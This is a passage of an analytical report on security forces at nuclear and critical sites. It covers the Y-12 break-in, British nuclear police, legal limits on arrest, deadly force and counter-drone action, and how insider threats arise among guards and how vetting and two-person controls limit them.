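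The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan Report to Congress* (2011) adds that the group did not specifically link its recommendations to a lower risk of strikes. The omission is odd because a strike had revived the debate, and GAO expected better career terms to make another one less likely.

Federal employment may now look less attractive to a union. Maine Public's *Trump admin. ends collective bargaining with 2 Portsmouth Naval Shipyard unions* (2026) reports that the administration ended agreements covering several hundred shipyard workers, under 2025 executive orders that cited national security. Unions have won injunctions protecting some other federal workers. Guards who became federal employees would give up the right to strike and could not count on collective bargaining rights in return.

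### Divided responsibility at Y-12

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) blamed the break-in by peace activists partly on the contracts, which divided security between two companies. The plant's operator, B&W Y-12, ran and tested the alarms and cameras, while a security company, WSI Oak Ridge, supplied and trained the guards under its own contract with NNSA.

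The guards therefore relied on equipment that another company had to repair. Officers said they often learned a device was out of service only when they tried to use it. WSI raised many concerns about a program of new security equipment and sometimes recommended delaying it. A group from both companies identified issues it considered significant for security, but the operator's project manager postponed many of them, treating them as later enhancements.

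When a device failed, the plant could send an officer to look instead, so one company's repair backlog added to the other company's workload. Meanwhile, WSI was under pressure to spend less, and had cut patrols and announced plans to eliminate 70 jobs.

Divided contracts explain only part of what went wrong that night. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle for a time, talking to a supervisor on a cell phone, and told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender. He didn't draw his weapon or secure them, and he let them take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived. Another officer had silenced an alarm without looking outside. WSI employed and trained both officers. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that, during the inspection that followed, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test for guards in a WSI official's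 patrol vehicle.

The government was supposed to oversee both companies. But federal officials at the site said NNSA's system of contractor self-assessment did not let them force the operator to make repairs as long as a substitute measure was in place. In 2014, GAO found that DOE and NNSA had scaled back their own inspections in the years before the break-in. Until the break-in, the operator's self-monitoring system did not track false alarms or equipment maintenance, two of the things that went wrong.

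NNSA moved quickly to put one company in charge. It turned WSI's contract into a subcontract under the operator, B&W (Oak Ridge Today, *B&W Y-12 notifies WSI Oak Ridge of possible contract termination*, 2012). At the end of September, on NNSA's recommendation, B&W announced that it would end the subcontract. It offered unionized guards jobs at their existing wages and benefits (Oak Ridge Today, *WSI Oak Ridge pledges to help B&W Y-12 during security transition*, 2012). By October 29, B&W had taken over the force and hired 560 of WSI's employees (Huotari, *B&W Y-12 takes over guard force, hires 560 WSI workers*, 2012).

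NNSA also changed the terms for the next contract to run Y-12 and Pantex, requiring the winning company to provide the guards without subcontracting the work. An earlier draft had also included guard work, but NNSA removed it under pressure from WSI, according to ExchangeMonitor (2014).

Others wanted to go further. Representative Michael Turner introduced a bill to have the military guard NNSA's sites, ExchangeMonitor reported. POGO's *Experts Recommend Federalizing Guard Forces at DOE Nuclear Weapons Facilities* says that three experts who wrote to the Energy Secretary all recommended a federal force. But by POGO's own account, former NRC chairman Richard Meserve, one of the three, thought a federal force might be unwarranted at that time, so the number who recommended it is closer to two.

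Putting everything under one company makes clear who has to fix a broken camera, but that company then judges more of its own work. This makes federal inspectors more important, yet NNSA's federal workforce fell from 1,991 in early fiscal 2025 to 1,755 in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12% Amid Nuclear Modernization Push*. These figures cover the whole agency, not just security.

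### Britain's nuclear police

Britain uses a dedicated police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary. The Energy Act 2004 created it and the Civil Nuclear Police Authority, a public body that oversees it. The constabulary's armed officers protect civil nuclear sites and nuclear material in transit, and they have police powers that a company's guards lack. Site operators pay for their protection, but the chief constable commands the officers. An unhappy operator can complain to the authority but can't hire a different police force.

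The constabulary had more than 1,800 officers and staff at 13 sites in England and Scotland at the end of March 2026, according to the UK Defence Journal. Its article *Nuclear police costs rise as stress cases nearly double* puts operating expenditure for 2025–26 at £178.7 million, up 16% from £154.1 million the year before. That is a little under £100,000 per employee. This doesn't show that police are cheaper than NNSA's guards, at roughly $300,000 per officer, because the British figure is spread over civilian staff as well and the two budgets may not cover the same things.

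The constabulary also provides more than 60% of the armed officers whom British police can call on in a surge, such as after a terrorist attack. Contract guards could not simply go and police a city. Sending officers elsewhere leaves fewer at the constabulary's own sites, which it must still cover around the clock.

The 2004 act tied the Civil Nuclear Constabulary closely to the civil nuclear industry. The Energy Act 2023 let it protect other sites with the government's consent. During 2025–26 it extended armed protection to four non-nuclear energy sites and stopped policing some older nuclear ones. In *CNC publishes Annual Report & Accounts 2025/26*, Chief Constable Simon Chesterman counted the expansion among the year's achievements. Officers can move to another site when a plant closes, and a newly protected site gets a trained force without having to build one, but more sites compete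 for the same officers.

That year may have been hard on the staff. Reported cases of workplace stress rose from 29 to 54 during an expansion, several closures and a reorganization. The numbers are small for a force of this size, though, and people may just have become more willing to report stress.

Police status has not solved the pension problem either. In 2016 the High Court ruled that the constabulary's officers did not count as members of a police force under pension law, and so could not claim the pension age of 60 that other police have. Much like the American guards, they had a physically demanding armed job and a retirement age better suited to office work. Because British police may not strike, they also lack the Pantex guards' main means of pressure.

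The Civil Nuclear Police Authority has to account for the force in public, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) went to Parliament in July 2026. A private security company has no similar duty to publish what its guards cost or how many of them report stress, although a client can require such reporting in the contract.

France has a similar but more military arrangement. The national gendarmerie, a police force whose members are legally soldiers, stations specialist platoons at nuclear power plants, and the operator, EDF, pays for them. In Canada, by contrast, the companies that run Ontario's large nuclear plants employ their own armed response officers.

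### Does the employer affect performance?

There is very little evidence on whether the type of contract affects how well guards perform. The six sites GAO studied had three kinds of contract, and only one site used a subcontractor, so even with perfect test scores GAO could not have separated the effect of the contract from that of the site. Most of the forces performed effectively in inspections. One received a "needs improvement" rating in 2008, but GAO did not name the site.

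After Y-12's operator took charge of the guards, it reported far fewer false alarms and two successful force-on-force exercises. Most of the guards were the same people, but the effect of changing their employer is hard to isolate because the plant's senior management, the condition of the cameras and the amount of attention from Washington had also changed. The operator also had a strong reason to report good news, because NNSA had just asked it to explain why it should keep its own contract. Peach Bottom, a reactor in Pennsylvania whose owner replaced contract guards with its own, presents the same problem because the change followed a scandal.

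A DOE-led review after the break-in found that the risks behind it were concentrated at Y-12 and not widespread at similar sites. In 2008, Nevada and Savannah River also had separate contracts for their guards. If they still did in 2012, separate contracts alone can't explain the break-in, though they may have made other failures worse.

Better evidence would come from giving the same tests to several forces before and after a change of employer, and comparing them with forces that kept the same employer. DOE's inspectors may hold some of these results, but outsiders are unlikely to see them because detailed scores could help an attacker.

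For a new site, the Y-12 case supports unified command more strongly than it supports any particular employer. A contract can put one manager in charge of both the guards and alarm repairs, even when the guards work for someone else. A dedicated police force makes this harder because the operator can't give orders to the chief constable. They would have to agree in advance how quickly the operator must repair a failed sensor and who pays for the extra officers until it is repaired.

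## The legal power to carry weapons and use deadly force

Whether a guard may lawfully tackle or shoot an intruder depends on the guard's legal powers, not the employer's orders. These powers determine whether guards may carry a weapon, which weapon, whether they may arrest people, and when they may use deadly force. A guard can have one of these powers without the others. For example, with federal approval, a guard at a US power reactor may carry a machine gun and still have no more power of arrest than any member of the public.

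### Officers at nuclear weapons sites

DOE's officers get their powers from section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The section lets the government authorize its own employees to carry firearms on duty. The government may do the same for contractors' employees who protect federal property, whether in transit or at sites it owns or has under contract. A private company's guard at Pantex can therefore carry a gun on federal authority.

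The same section lets these officers arrest people without a warrant, but only for crimes that involve government property in official custody or violate the Atomic Energy Act. A contractor's officer may make such an arrest only if the suspect is in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it, and otherwise has to call the police.

Part 1047 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers*, lists the crimes for which DOE's officers can make arrests. It treats stealing government property worth more than $100 as a felony, so an officer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect did it. Trespassing on a DOE site is a misdemeanor, so the officer must witness it. Officers have no special power to make arrests for state crimes unless the state or a federal law enforcement agency has granted it, but they can make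 a citizen's arrest where state law allows.

The Department of Energy (2015) added the crime of assaulting or impeding a federal officer, but only officers who are federal employees can make arrests for it. The change probably helps the federal convoy agents most. If an intruder punches a contract guard, the guard may have to rely on a citizen's arrest.

Officers may search the person they arrest for weapons and evidence. They must explain the right to remain silent, unless doing so would be dangerous, and hand the suspect over to police or federal agents as soon as practicable. They shouldn't normally question the suspect before the handover, but they may if safety requires it, for example to find a bomb.

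### Shooting to protect nuclear material

Part 1047 defines deadly force as force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious injury. Officers may use it only in extreme necessity, when milder means have failed or cannot reasonably be used. They may use it to defend themselves against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent serious crimes that put others in the same danger, such as blowing up an occupied building.

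DOE officers may also use deadly force when it reasonably appears necessary to stop someone from stealing, sabotaging or taking control of a nuclear weapon. The same applies to special nuclear material when officers know or reasonably believe that at least a Category II quantity is present. DOE treats these offenses as posing a significant threat of death or serious injury in themselves, so an officer doesn't have to show that a thief threatened anyone or would have built a bomb.

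The threshold depends on how much material is in the area, not how much the thief is carrying. Three kilograms of uranium-235 as pure metal is Category II, so an officer guarding that amount could shoot a thief who had taken only 200 grams, if nothing less would stop him. This is sensible because the officer can't measure how much the thief has taken. If the area held only 900 grams, which is below Category II, the officer would need another justification, such as a threat to someone's life.

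Officers may also shoot to prevent the escape of someone who has committed one of these offenses, but only if it reasonably appears necessary. This matters for containment because a thief may already be driving toward the gate. Officers must order the person to halt before firing, if feasible, and may not fire warning shots.

The 2012 break-in at Y-12 shows why guards can't justify shooting intruders just for being near nuclear material. The activists hammered on the storage building's outer wall but were not about to get inside, and officers could have stopped them by hand. I don't think the first officer to arrive could have justified shooting them.

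Part 1047 also applies to officers who guard classified information, but it doesn't include the theft of that information among the grounds for deadly force. If someone runs off with a drive full of weapon designs, an officer may chase and arrest him but may not shoot him just to recover the drive. The rule is narrower still at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, DOE's emergency oil store. Under *Exercise of arrest authority* in the Code of Federal Regulations, officers there may use deadly force only to protect themselves or other people at the site from an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

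### Reactor guards and state law

Guards at power reactors depend mostly on state law, because section 161k is for protecting federal property and generally doesn't cover them. The Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to train armed officers to resist sabotage with enough force to counter the force used against them. That includes deadly force in self-defense, in defense of others, or in any other circumstances that state or federal law allows. This training requirement doesn't give reactor guards DOE's broader power to shoot to protect nuclear material.

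The difference matters little against the attackers in the design basis threat, who are armed and would give guards ample grounds for self-defense. A harder case is an unarmed saboteur, such as a man with a wrench who gets into a pump room and ignores an order to stop. Defense of others usually requires an imminent threat, so a guard who shot him to protect people living nearby might struggle to justify it, because the fuel would take time to overheat and other pumps could still be working.

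A state can reduce that uncertainty by passing a law specifically for nuclear guards, as Arizona has done with its statute on the use of force by armed guards at commercial nuclear plants. A company with reactors in several states needs to check its instructions to guards against each state's law. If plants begin to rely on police, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026, those officers will have their own powers of arrest.

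### What section 161A changed

State and federal law can also limit which guns a reactor guard carries. Some states ban certain semiautomatic rifles or large magazines, and federal law bars most private possession of machine guns. In 2005, Congress added section 161A to the Atomic Energy Act to let the NRC override such bans. The U.S. Code's *Use of firearms by security personnel* (2014) lets the NRC authorize its licensees' guards to use these weapons when their official duties require them. The guards need firearms training and a fingerprint-based background check, and they must be protecting a site or property that the NRC has designated.

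The NRC was slow to make this power generally available. Section 161A took effect only in September 2009, when the agency published guidelines that the Attorney General had approved. Ten licensees at eight sites later asked for permission, and two withdrew. The NRC approved the other eight, at seven sites, by individual orders in 2015 and 2016.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced that process with a general rule, which took effect in April 2023, almost 18 years after the law passed. A company can apply for "stand-alone preemption authority", as the eight licensees had received, which lets its guards use firearms that state, local or certain federal laws would otherwise prohibit. It can also apply for that authority combined with permission for "enhanced weapons", meaning machine guns, short-barreled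 rifles and short-barreled shotguns.

The detailed conditions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization for use of enhanced weapons and preemption of firearms laws*. Reactors, sites with the NRC's highest category of weapons-usable material, and spent-fuel stores and shipments are eligible. A company that wants enhanced weapons must specify the number and type, submit its security and training plans, and assess the danger to people outside the site from both deliberate and accidental shots. This assessment is useful because machine-gun fire that misses an attacker can travel well beyond the fence.

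The weapons must be registered to the power company, even when a security contractor employs the guards. The company must count them every month and check every serial number once a year. It needs new approval to change the type or number of weapons, so it can't quickly increase its firepower after a new threat appears.

Section 161A gives guards no power of arrest. The 2023 rule does not change the existing requirements on the use of force, so a guard with a machine gun has no wider right to shoot than one with a rifle.

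### Ordinary private guards

Section 161A covers only NRC licensees, and section 161k covers federal property, so neither applies to guards at an ordinary commercial data center, who work under state law. Most states license guards, usually after a criminal-record check and some training, and require a separate permit to carry a gun. In Texas, the Department of Public Safety licenses "noncommissioned" officers, who are unarmed, and "commissioned" officers, who may be armed. California registers guards and issues a firearms permit separately. The choice of weapon also depends on state law. California has long banned many semiautomatic rifles that Texas allows.

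A guard license usually doesn't give its holder police powers. Guards mostly rely on citizen's arrest, which state law allows anyone to make. In California, anyone may arrest a person who commits a crime in front of them, including a misdemeanor such as criminal trespass, but must hand the suspect to the police or a judge without unnecessary delay. Texas generally limits citizen's arrest to felonies and offenses against the public peace, though a separate rule lets anyone seize stolen goods and hold the suspected thief for the police.

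A mistaken citizen's arrest can lead to a lawsuit for false imprisonment. Many employers therefore tell guards only to observe and report, even when state law would let them do more. Some states give guards wider powers. In Virginia, which has many data centers, a registered armed guard may arrest people for offenses committed in the guard's presence on the premises the guard's company is contracted to protect.

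In most states, guards may use reasonable, nondeadly force to protect property, but may use deadly force only to protect people. California's Supreme Court applied this principle in People v. Ceballos (1974). Ceballos had rigged a gun to fire at anyone who opened his garage door, and it shot a teenage burglar. The court upheld Ceballos's conviction because a burglary that doesn't threaten death or serious injury can't justify deadly force.

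Texas goes further. Section 9.42 of its Penal Code allows deadly force to protect land or "tangible, movable property" if the person reasonably believes it is immediately necessary to prevent certain crimes. These include arson, burglary and robbery at any hour, and theft and criminal mischief at night. The person must also reasonably believe that nothing else would protect or recover the property, or that using less force would expose someone to a substantial risk of death or serious injury. The next section extends the rule to another person's property when the owner has asked for protection or the defender has a legal duty to provide it, which would normally cover a hired guard.

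This rule is less helpful for protecting data, because a copied file, unlike a stolen server, probably isn't tangible and movable. An intruder who breaks into a building to commit a felony is a burglar even if he plans only to copy files, so a guard might have grounds to stop him at the door. It is much less clear that the guard could legally shoot him as he leaves carrying only his own drive.

### Police and private guards in Britain

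British guards and nuclear police differ more in the weapons they may carry than in how much force they may use. In England and Wales, the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows anyone, whether an armed constable or an unarmed guard, to use reasonable force to prevent crime or help make a lawful arrest.

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's officers have the powers of a constable at the nuclear sites they protect and within five kilometers of them. They may arrest someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, if the arrest is necessary, and the force can issue them firearms. Human rights law requires any lethal force to be absolutely necessary, so they may not shoot a thief merely to save property. In practice, armed police fire to stop a threat to life.

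Private guards in Britain work unarmed. Contract guards need a license from the Security Industry Authority, a government regulator, but the license gives them no special power of arrest. In England and Wales, they may make a citizen's arrest for more serious offenses, such as burglary, but only if the arrest is necessary, for example to stop the suspect from escaping or causing damage, and a police officer could not reasonably make it instead.

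### An intruder with tools

Suppose a man climbs a fence at 2 a.m. and walks toward a locked, empty server hall carrying bolt cutters and a drill. He ignores an order to stop but threatens no one. The table shows what each kind of guard could do if the hall were on their site.

| Guard | Stop or hold him | Shoot him |
|---|---|---|
| DOE officer | Yes, for trespassing in front of the officer | No, unless he is going after a nuclear weapon or nuclear material covered by Part 1047 and nothing less will stop him |
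| Reactor guard | Yes, within state law | No, unless he endangers lives or state law gives nuclear guards wider powers |
| Private guard in Texas | May use force to end the trespass, with limited power to arrest | Possibly, if he is about to commit burglary and the other conditions apply |
| Private guard in California | May arrest him for criminal trespass | No |
| UK nuclear constable | May arrest him on reasonable suspicion of a crime | No |
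| British private guard | May remove him, or arrest him for attempted burglary if no constable can do it in time | No, and has no gun |

Even in Texas, a guard would find it hard to justify shooting the intruder while he is still in the yard, because the door is locked, a second guard could help hold him, and the police may be on their way. The case for shooting becomes stronger if he cuts through the door and the guard is alone, but a jury might still decide that the guard could have waited.

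If the man swings the drill at a guard's head, self-defense applies everywhere in the table. The guard may then use reasonable force against that threat, and an armed guard may be justified in shooting. Guards must still approach him carefully, because one who rushes in alone may turn a trespass into a deadly fight.

The narrow rule makes sense because guards can mistake workers for intruders. Someone carrying tools toward a server hall at night may be a technician who has come to fix a cooling unit and can't hear the order over the fans. A guard with a wider right to shoot could kill that technician. The officers at Y-12 made the opposite mistake when they assumed that intruders were maintenance workers.

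The rule affects how planners should size a force. A combat model assumes that officers open fire, which they usually can't do lawfully against an intruder who only walks and cuts locks. Two fit guards who can restrain such an intruder, or a door that holds until more guards arrive, may be more useful than one guard with a rifle. Armed guards are still necessary if the attackers might bring guns, since unarmed guards would then have to retreat.

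### Who may disable a drone

A private guard has even less freedom to act against a drone. US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down can be a federal felony, even over the site the guard protects. Jamming a drone's radio link violates communications law, and taking over its controls may violate laws against hacking and wiretapping.

Congress has exempted certain government agencies from some of these laws. The Departments of Defense and Energy can disable drones that threaten some of their own sites, including DOE's nuclear sites, and the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security can protect a wider range of places and events. In December 2025, the annual defense act extended this power to state and local police and prison agencies whose officers have federal training and certification. The act did not extend it to private companies, so guards at a reactor or data center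 still can't lawfully disable a drone on their own authority.

A guard who shot down a drone about to drop a bomb on someone might argue that it was necessary to save a life. A court might accept that argument afterwards, but a company can't base its security plan on it.

Calling certified police is the lawful alternative, but they would often arrive too late. A drone flying at 15 meters per second covers three kilometers in 200 seconds, while the first patrol car in the earlier rural example took 21 minutes. An operator could ask police to station a certified team at the site during a known threat, though few departments could spare one permanently.

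A private operator can still watch for drones with cameras, microphones and properly licensed radar. Most drones in the United States must broadcast their identity, their location and the location of the pilot or takeoff point, and anyone may receive that signal. Guards can use it to direct police to a careless hobbyist, but an attacker will probably turn the broadcast off. Equipment that intercepts the private link between drone and pilot carries more legal risk, so a company should get legal advice before buying it.

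The operator can also move people indoors, hide exposed equipment from view, and hang nets over cooling units and transformers. A net works before the police arrive and doesn't require anyone to take control of the drone or shoot it down. It won't stop a large explosive, though, and it has to leave enough room for airflow and for technicians to work.

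## Vetting guards and limiting what a disloyal guard can do

The weapons and powers that let guards stop an attacker also make a disloyal guard dangerous. Guards hold keys, know the patrol schedule and the response plan, and often control the alarms. Theft can also be easier for a guard than for an engineer, because the guard may only have to get the stolen item past one colleague.

A guard who helps outsiders can ruin a site's defense just by unlocking doors, even if the officers and sensors stay the same. In Sandia's sabotage exercise, attackers spend 105 seconds breaking through two sets of doors. If a guard leaves both unlocked, the last alarm that gives the officers the 146 seconds they need is at the outer wall, where the chance of detecting anyone is only 1%.

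### How often guards are the insiders

In *Insider Crime*, a RAND study for the Department of Energy, Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues (1990) studied ordinary crimes because criminals had rarely attacked nuclear sites. They collected 97 crimes by employees, such as bank thefts and armored-car robberies, that in some way resembled a possible nuclear crime. They dropped 22, mostly because the public record was too thin or the case was unsolved, and another 13 because the victims would not cooperate. For the other 62, they used published reports and interviewed detectives and the victims' security managers.

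| Who took part | Crimes | Crimes involving guards |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders working with outsiders | 32 | 9 |
| Several insiders together | 12 | 2 |
| One insider alone | 18 | 4 |
| Total | 62 | 15 |

Many of the targets had no guards. At those that did, guards were responsible for 41% of the crimes, which implies that about 37 targets were guarded.

The study left out crimes that outsiders committed without inside help, so it doesn't show that guards commit 41% of all crimes at guarded sites. It also doesn't give the share of the victims' employees who were guards. Guards may make up most of the staff at an armored-car company, in which case 41% would be unremarkable. The figure is based on only 15 crimes, so one more or one fewer would move it by almost three percentage points. The victims who refused to cooperate were mostly armored-car companies and banks, so the missing cases may have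 involved guards more often than the cases studied.

Hoffman and colleagues warned that their sample was selective and could not be used to predict who would become dangerous. None of the victims had security as strong as a nuclear site's. Still, the study gives good reason to treat guards as possible insider threats.

These crimes also took little skill. The researchers judged only 29% of the 62 to be well planned. All the guards who acted alone used their normal access to steal what they were protecting. Poor supervision contributed to 21 of the crimes. In eight, one person had sole charge of the valuables, and in eight, including some of the same cases, the site had no alarm that rang elsewhere.

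Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites the 41% figure in arguing that more guards don't automatically mean more security. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to help attackers, a site with 72 guards, as in the earlier illustrative payroll, has about a 7% chance of employing at least one willing guard. With 144 guards, the chance is about 13%. The extra guards may still be worth hiring, but only if the site organizes their work so that guards watch each other.

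Bunn and Sagan argue that managers of carefully selected staff come to believe that betrayal happens only in other organizations. They note that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Their paper is a collection of failures, so it helps show how vetting fails but can't show how often it works.

### Four ways guards have failed

Some insiders only supply information. Two supervisors at an armored-car company belonged to the Order, a white supremacist group, and told the group enough to steal $3.6 million. They then gave it maps and sketches of the company's central vault for a second robbery. Searching employees at the exit doesn't stop this, because they can carry the information in their heads. A site can make some of the information obsolete by changing routes, codes and patrol times.

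A guard who knows a company's procedures can get into a site without a key. In another of RAND's cases, an armored-car guard went to a branch where he didn't work and convinced the staff that the company had assigned him there for the day. Two hours later he grabbed a shotgun, handcuffed two workers and left with several bags of cash and an accomplice disguised as an employee. He knew what a real reassignment looked like, and the staff evidently didn't routinely check them. A phone call to his usual branch would probably have exposed him.

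The murder of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi shows how much harm trusted guards can do with their own weapons. In June 1984, her government sent forces against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After death threats, officials added guards at her residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Some proposed moving Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her house. On October 31, two Sikh guards killed her. One was a longtime favorite and the other had recently joined.

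Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security staff for political reasons. But the officials had warned about Sikhs as a group, not these two men in particular, and removing every Sikh would have punished many loyal guards. A random roster would have treated all guards alike and might have kept the two men apart that morning, though one armed man would have been enough to carry out the attack.

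Vetting can also miss warning signs that other people already know about. A guard at an electronics warehouse invited the leader of a crime ring to steal $2.7 million worth of microchips while the guard was on duty alone. The guard's previous employer had fired him for dealing drugs. The company's policy required a reference check, but its security director admitted that probably nobody had done one. Hoffman and colleagues add that a check might have found nothing, because the law restricted what former employers could reveal.

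A similar failure occurred at nuclear plants. Sharif Mobley did maintenance and carried supplies at five US plants between 2002 and 2008. He was allowed to move around without an escort, except in the vital areas. According to an NRC report that Bunn and Sagan cite, he called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of the union members reported him.

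In March 2010, Yemen arrested Mobley over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda and accused him of shooting a guard while trying to escape. The case shows that a reporting rule can fail even when the remarks are blunt and several people hear them, though it doesn't show that Mobley planned to attack a plant.

### Screening officers at weapons sites

A DOE officer who protects nuclear weapons or Category I material needs a "Q" clearance, which the department grants after a background investigation, and certification under the Human Reliability Program (HRP), which the officer must renew at least every 12 months. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* describes the HRP as a continuous check on people's reliability and physical and mental fitness, so it covers illness and drinking as well as disloyalty.

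The conditions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification* include annual training, signed consent to the checks, and no use of hallucinogens in the past five years. The table lists the main checks and some of their likely limits.

| Check | How often | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security review of the officer's file | Every year | Arrests, debts, false statements | A plan the officer has told nobody about |
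| Supervisor's review | Every year | Rule-breaking, absences, changes in mood | A model employee who steals |
| Medical assessment and interview with a psychologist | Every year, with a psychological test every third year | Illness, addiction, severe stress | A healthy person who wants money |
| Drug and alcohol tests | At random, at least once every 12 months | Recent use | Almost everything about loyalty |
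| Counterintelligence evaluation, sometimes with a polygraph | For designated positions | Contact with foreign agents | A person who can pass a polygraph, as the CIA officer and spy Aldrich Ames did |

Some rules make it harder to hide a problem. An officer has at most two hours to appear for an unannounced test. After five consecutive days of sick leave, an officer must see a site doctor or psychologist before returning to normal duties. If doubts remain about someone's eligibility, the department must resolve them against that person.

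According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, one management official considers the supervisor's review, the medical assessment and the test results together before making a recommendation. Bunn and Sagan's account of the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, an Army base in Texas, shows the danger of keeping such records apart. Major Nidal Hasan, who killed 13 people there, had voiced support for suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors for years. The detailed files on him stayed at his local post, while the formal evaluations that an investigator later read were all positive. A reviewer with both sets of files would have had a better chance of seeing the problem.

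The HRP also has a gap, because the certifying official may renew an officer's certification when the security review isn't finished within 12 months, as long as the officer still has a clearance. The alternative is to remove the officer temporarily because of a backlog the officer didn't cause, which would leave the site short of guards.

The program's legal future is also less certain than it was. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule published in May, adds conditional expiration dates to many of the department's regulations, including those for the HRP. A listed regulation expires unless the department extends it before its date. The certification requirements were still in the federal regulations in August 2026. If they expired, a site could continue the same checks by contract, but officers and managers would lose a common legal standard.

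### Screening guards at reactors

Reactor guards need what the NRC calls unescorted access authorization. Under section 73.56 of its regulations, the power company or its contractor checks the applicant's identity, employment, credit, reputation and criminal record, and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and coworkers must then watch for worrying behavior. This vetting is more than many ordinary contract guards undergo, but it is not a government security clearance.

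The company must also test for drugs and alcohol under a separate fitness-for-duty rule, which includes a section on fatigue (eCFR). The number of random tests each year must equal at least half the number of people in the program. At that minimum rate, about 61% of people in the program will go a year without a random test, because someone who has just been tested can be picked again. At a DOE weapons site, everyone in the HRP gets at least one random test a year.

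In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a lower random testing rate for most of these employees and the use of saliva samples. If the rate fell to 25%, for example, about 78% of them would go a year without a random test. That may be a reasonable way to save money if few people fail, but a low failure rate under frequent testing doesn't show how people would behave if they were tested less often.

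A drug test is a poor measure of loyalty, but drug use can create a need for money. RAND's database includes 32 crimes that insiders committed with outsiders. Six had some connection with drugs, and in three of those six the insiders needed money to buy drugs. One of these insiders was a museum guard who had passed a thorough background check.

Passing a check is also weak evidence of what a person will do years later. RAND's database includes four insiders whose employers had screened them thoroughly, including for criminal records. One had worked for the employer for 17 years. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a 1980 NRC study that found better screening could have prevented only 15% of the insider incidents it examined.

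### Why most warnings are false alarms

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when disloyal guards are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 guards would help attackers. The screen catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of loyal guards. Investigators then examine everyone flagged, with the same success and error rates. These numbers are illustrative because the real ones are unknown.

| | Disloyal guards | Loyal guards | Share who are disloyal |
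|---|---|---|---|
| All guards | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the screen | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Still suspect after investigation | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |

The screen puts about 62 loyal guards under suspicion for every disloyal one. If the employer dismissed everyone under suspicion, it would lose 5% of its force and still employ two of the 10 guards who would help attackers. The investigation clears most of the loyal guards but also some of the disloyal ones, so an average of 3.6 of the 10 remain. The investigation works this well only if the investigators don't repeat the screen's mistakes. If both rely on the same flattering reference, the second check adds little.

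If half the guards flagged by the first screen are to be disloyal, the screen can wrongly flag only about 0.08% of loyal guards. A psychological interview is unlikely to be that accurate. *NC3 Insider Threats*, a Nautilus Institute paper on nuclear command systems, supports screening people anyway because a disaster, though unlikely, could be catastrophic. That risk justifies investigating flagged guards, but it doesn't justify treating them all as guilty.

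The same arithmetic applies to warnings from colleagues. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the saboteurs had already drawn attention for worrying behavior. The study looked only at people who went on to commit sabotage, so it doesn't show how often loyal people behave the same way. If 10% of loyal guards also do something worrying in a year, a list of everyone who did would contain about 10 disloyal guards and 999 loyal ones.

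Screening works better for common problems. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 guards have a serious drinking problem, and a medical assessment catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would flag 160 people with the problem and 98 without it, so 62% of the flags would be correct. The HRP may therefore be much better at finding guards who are unfit to carry a gun than at finding traitors. Screening may also discourage some dishonest people from applying, though nobody can count how many.

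### Making betrayal harder

Some disloyal guards will pass every check, so a site has to limit what any one guard can do. The Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* likewise argues that no single measure, such as a background check, is enough. Under the HRP rule, before managers add a new position to the program, they are to look for controls that would make it less sensitive and use them where practicable.

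The simplest control is to have guards work in pairs wherever one person alone could open a vault or let attackers in. The warehouse guard in RAND's database who let in the microchip thieves was working alone, and his employer later stopped posting guards alone. A second person at a round-the-clock post costs about $584,000 a year at the earlier illustrative rate, so a site can save money by pairing guards only at its most sensitive points and keeping lone patrols elsewhere.

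Partners also have to stay together. A guard at a Chicago armored-car company persuaded the two colleagues on duty with him to leave, then let in six accomplices and escaped with $4.3 million. The rule needs to require that if one guard leaves, the vault stays locked until a replacement arrives, and the lock should enforce this.

Splitting keys or codes between two guards limits what a disloyal one can do, because neither can open the door alone. A Nevada bank had a policy that no employee could open the vault alone but didn't enforce it, and a supervisor who knew the combination came back at night with two accomplices and stole $2.7 million. At one armored-car company, employees had written supposedly secret vault codes inside their lockers.

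Coercion can defeat even a working two-person lock. In 2004, robbers disguised as police went to the homes of two managers of Northern Bank in Northern Ireland and took their families hostage. The vault needed both managers, and the robbers forced both to help them steal about £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. If the lock had also needed approval from someone at another location, the robbers would have had to find that person too. This safeguard would work best if outsiders couldn't easily discover who that person was.

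Two guards may also conspire. Several insiders acted together in 12 of the 62 crimes in RAND's database, and eight more crimes involved several insiders as well as outsiders, for a total of 20, or 32%. Bunn and Sagan put the share at about 10%, which seems too low given these counts. They disagree with the nuclear security experts in a survey they cite, none of whom rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

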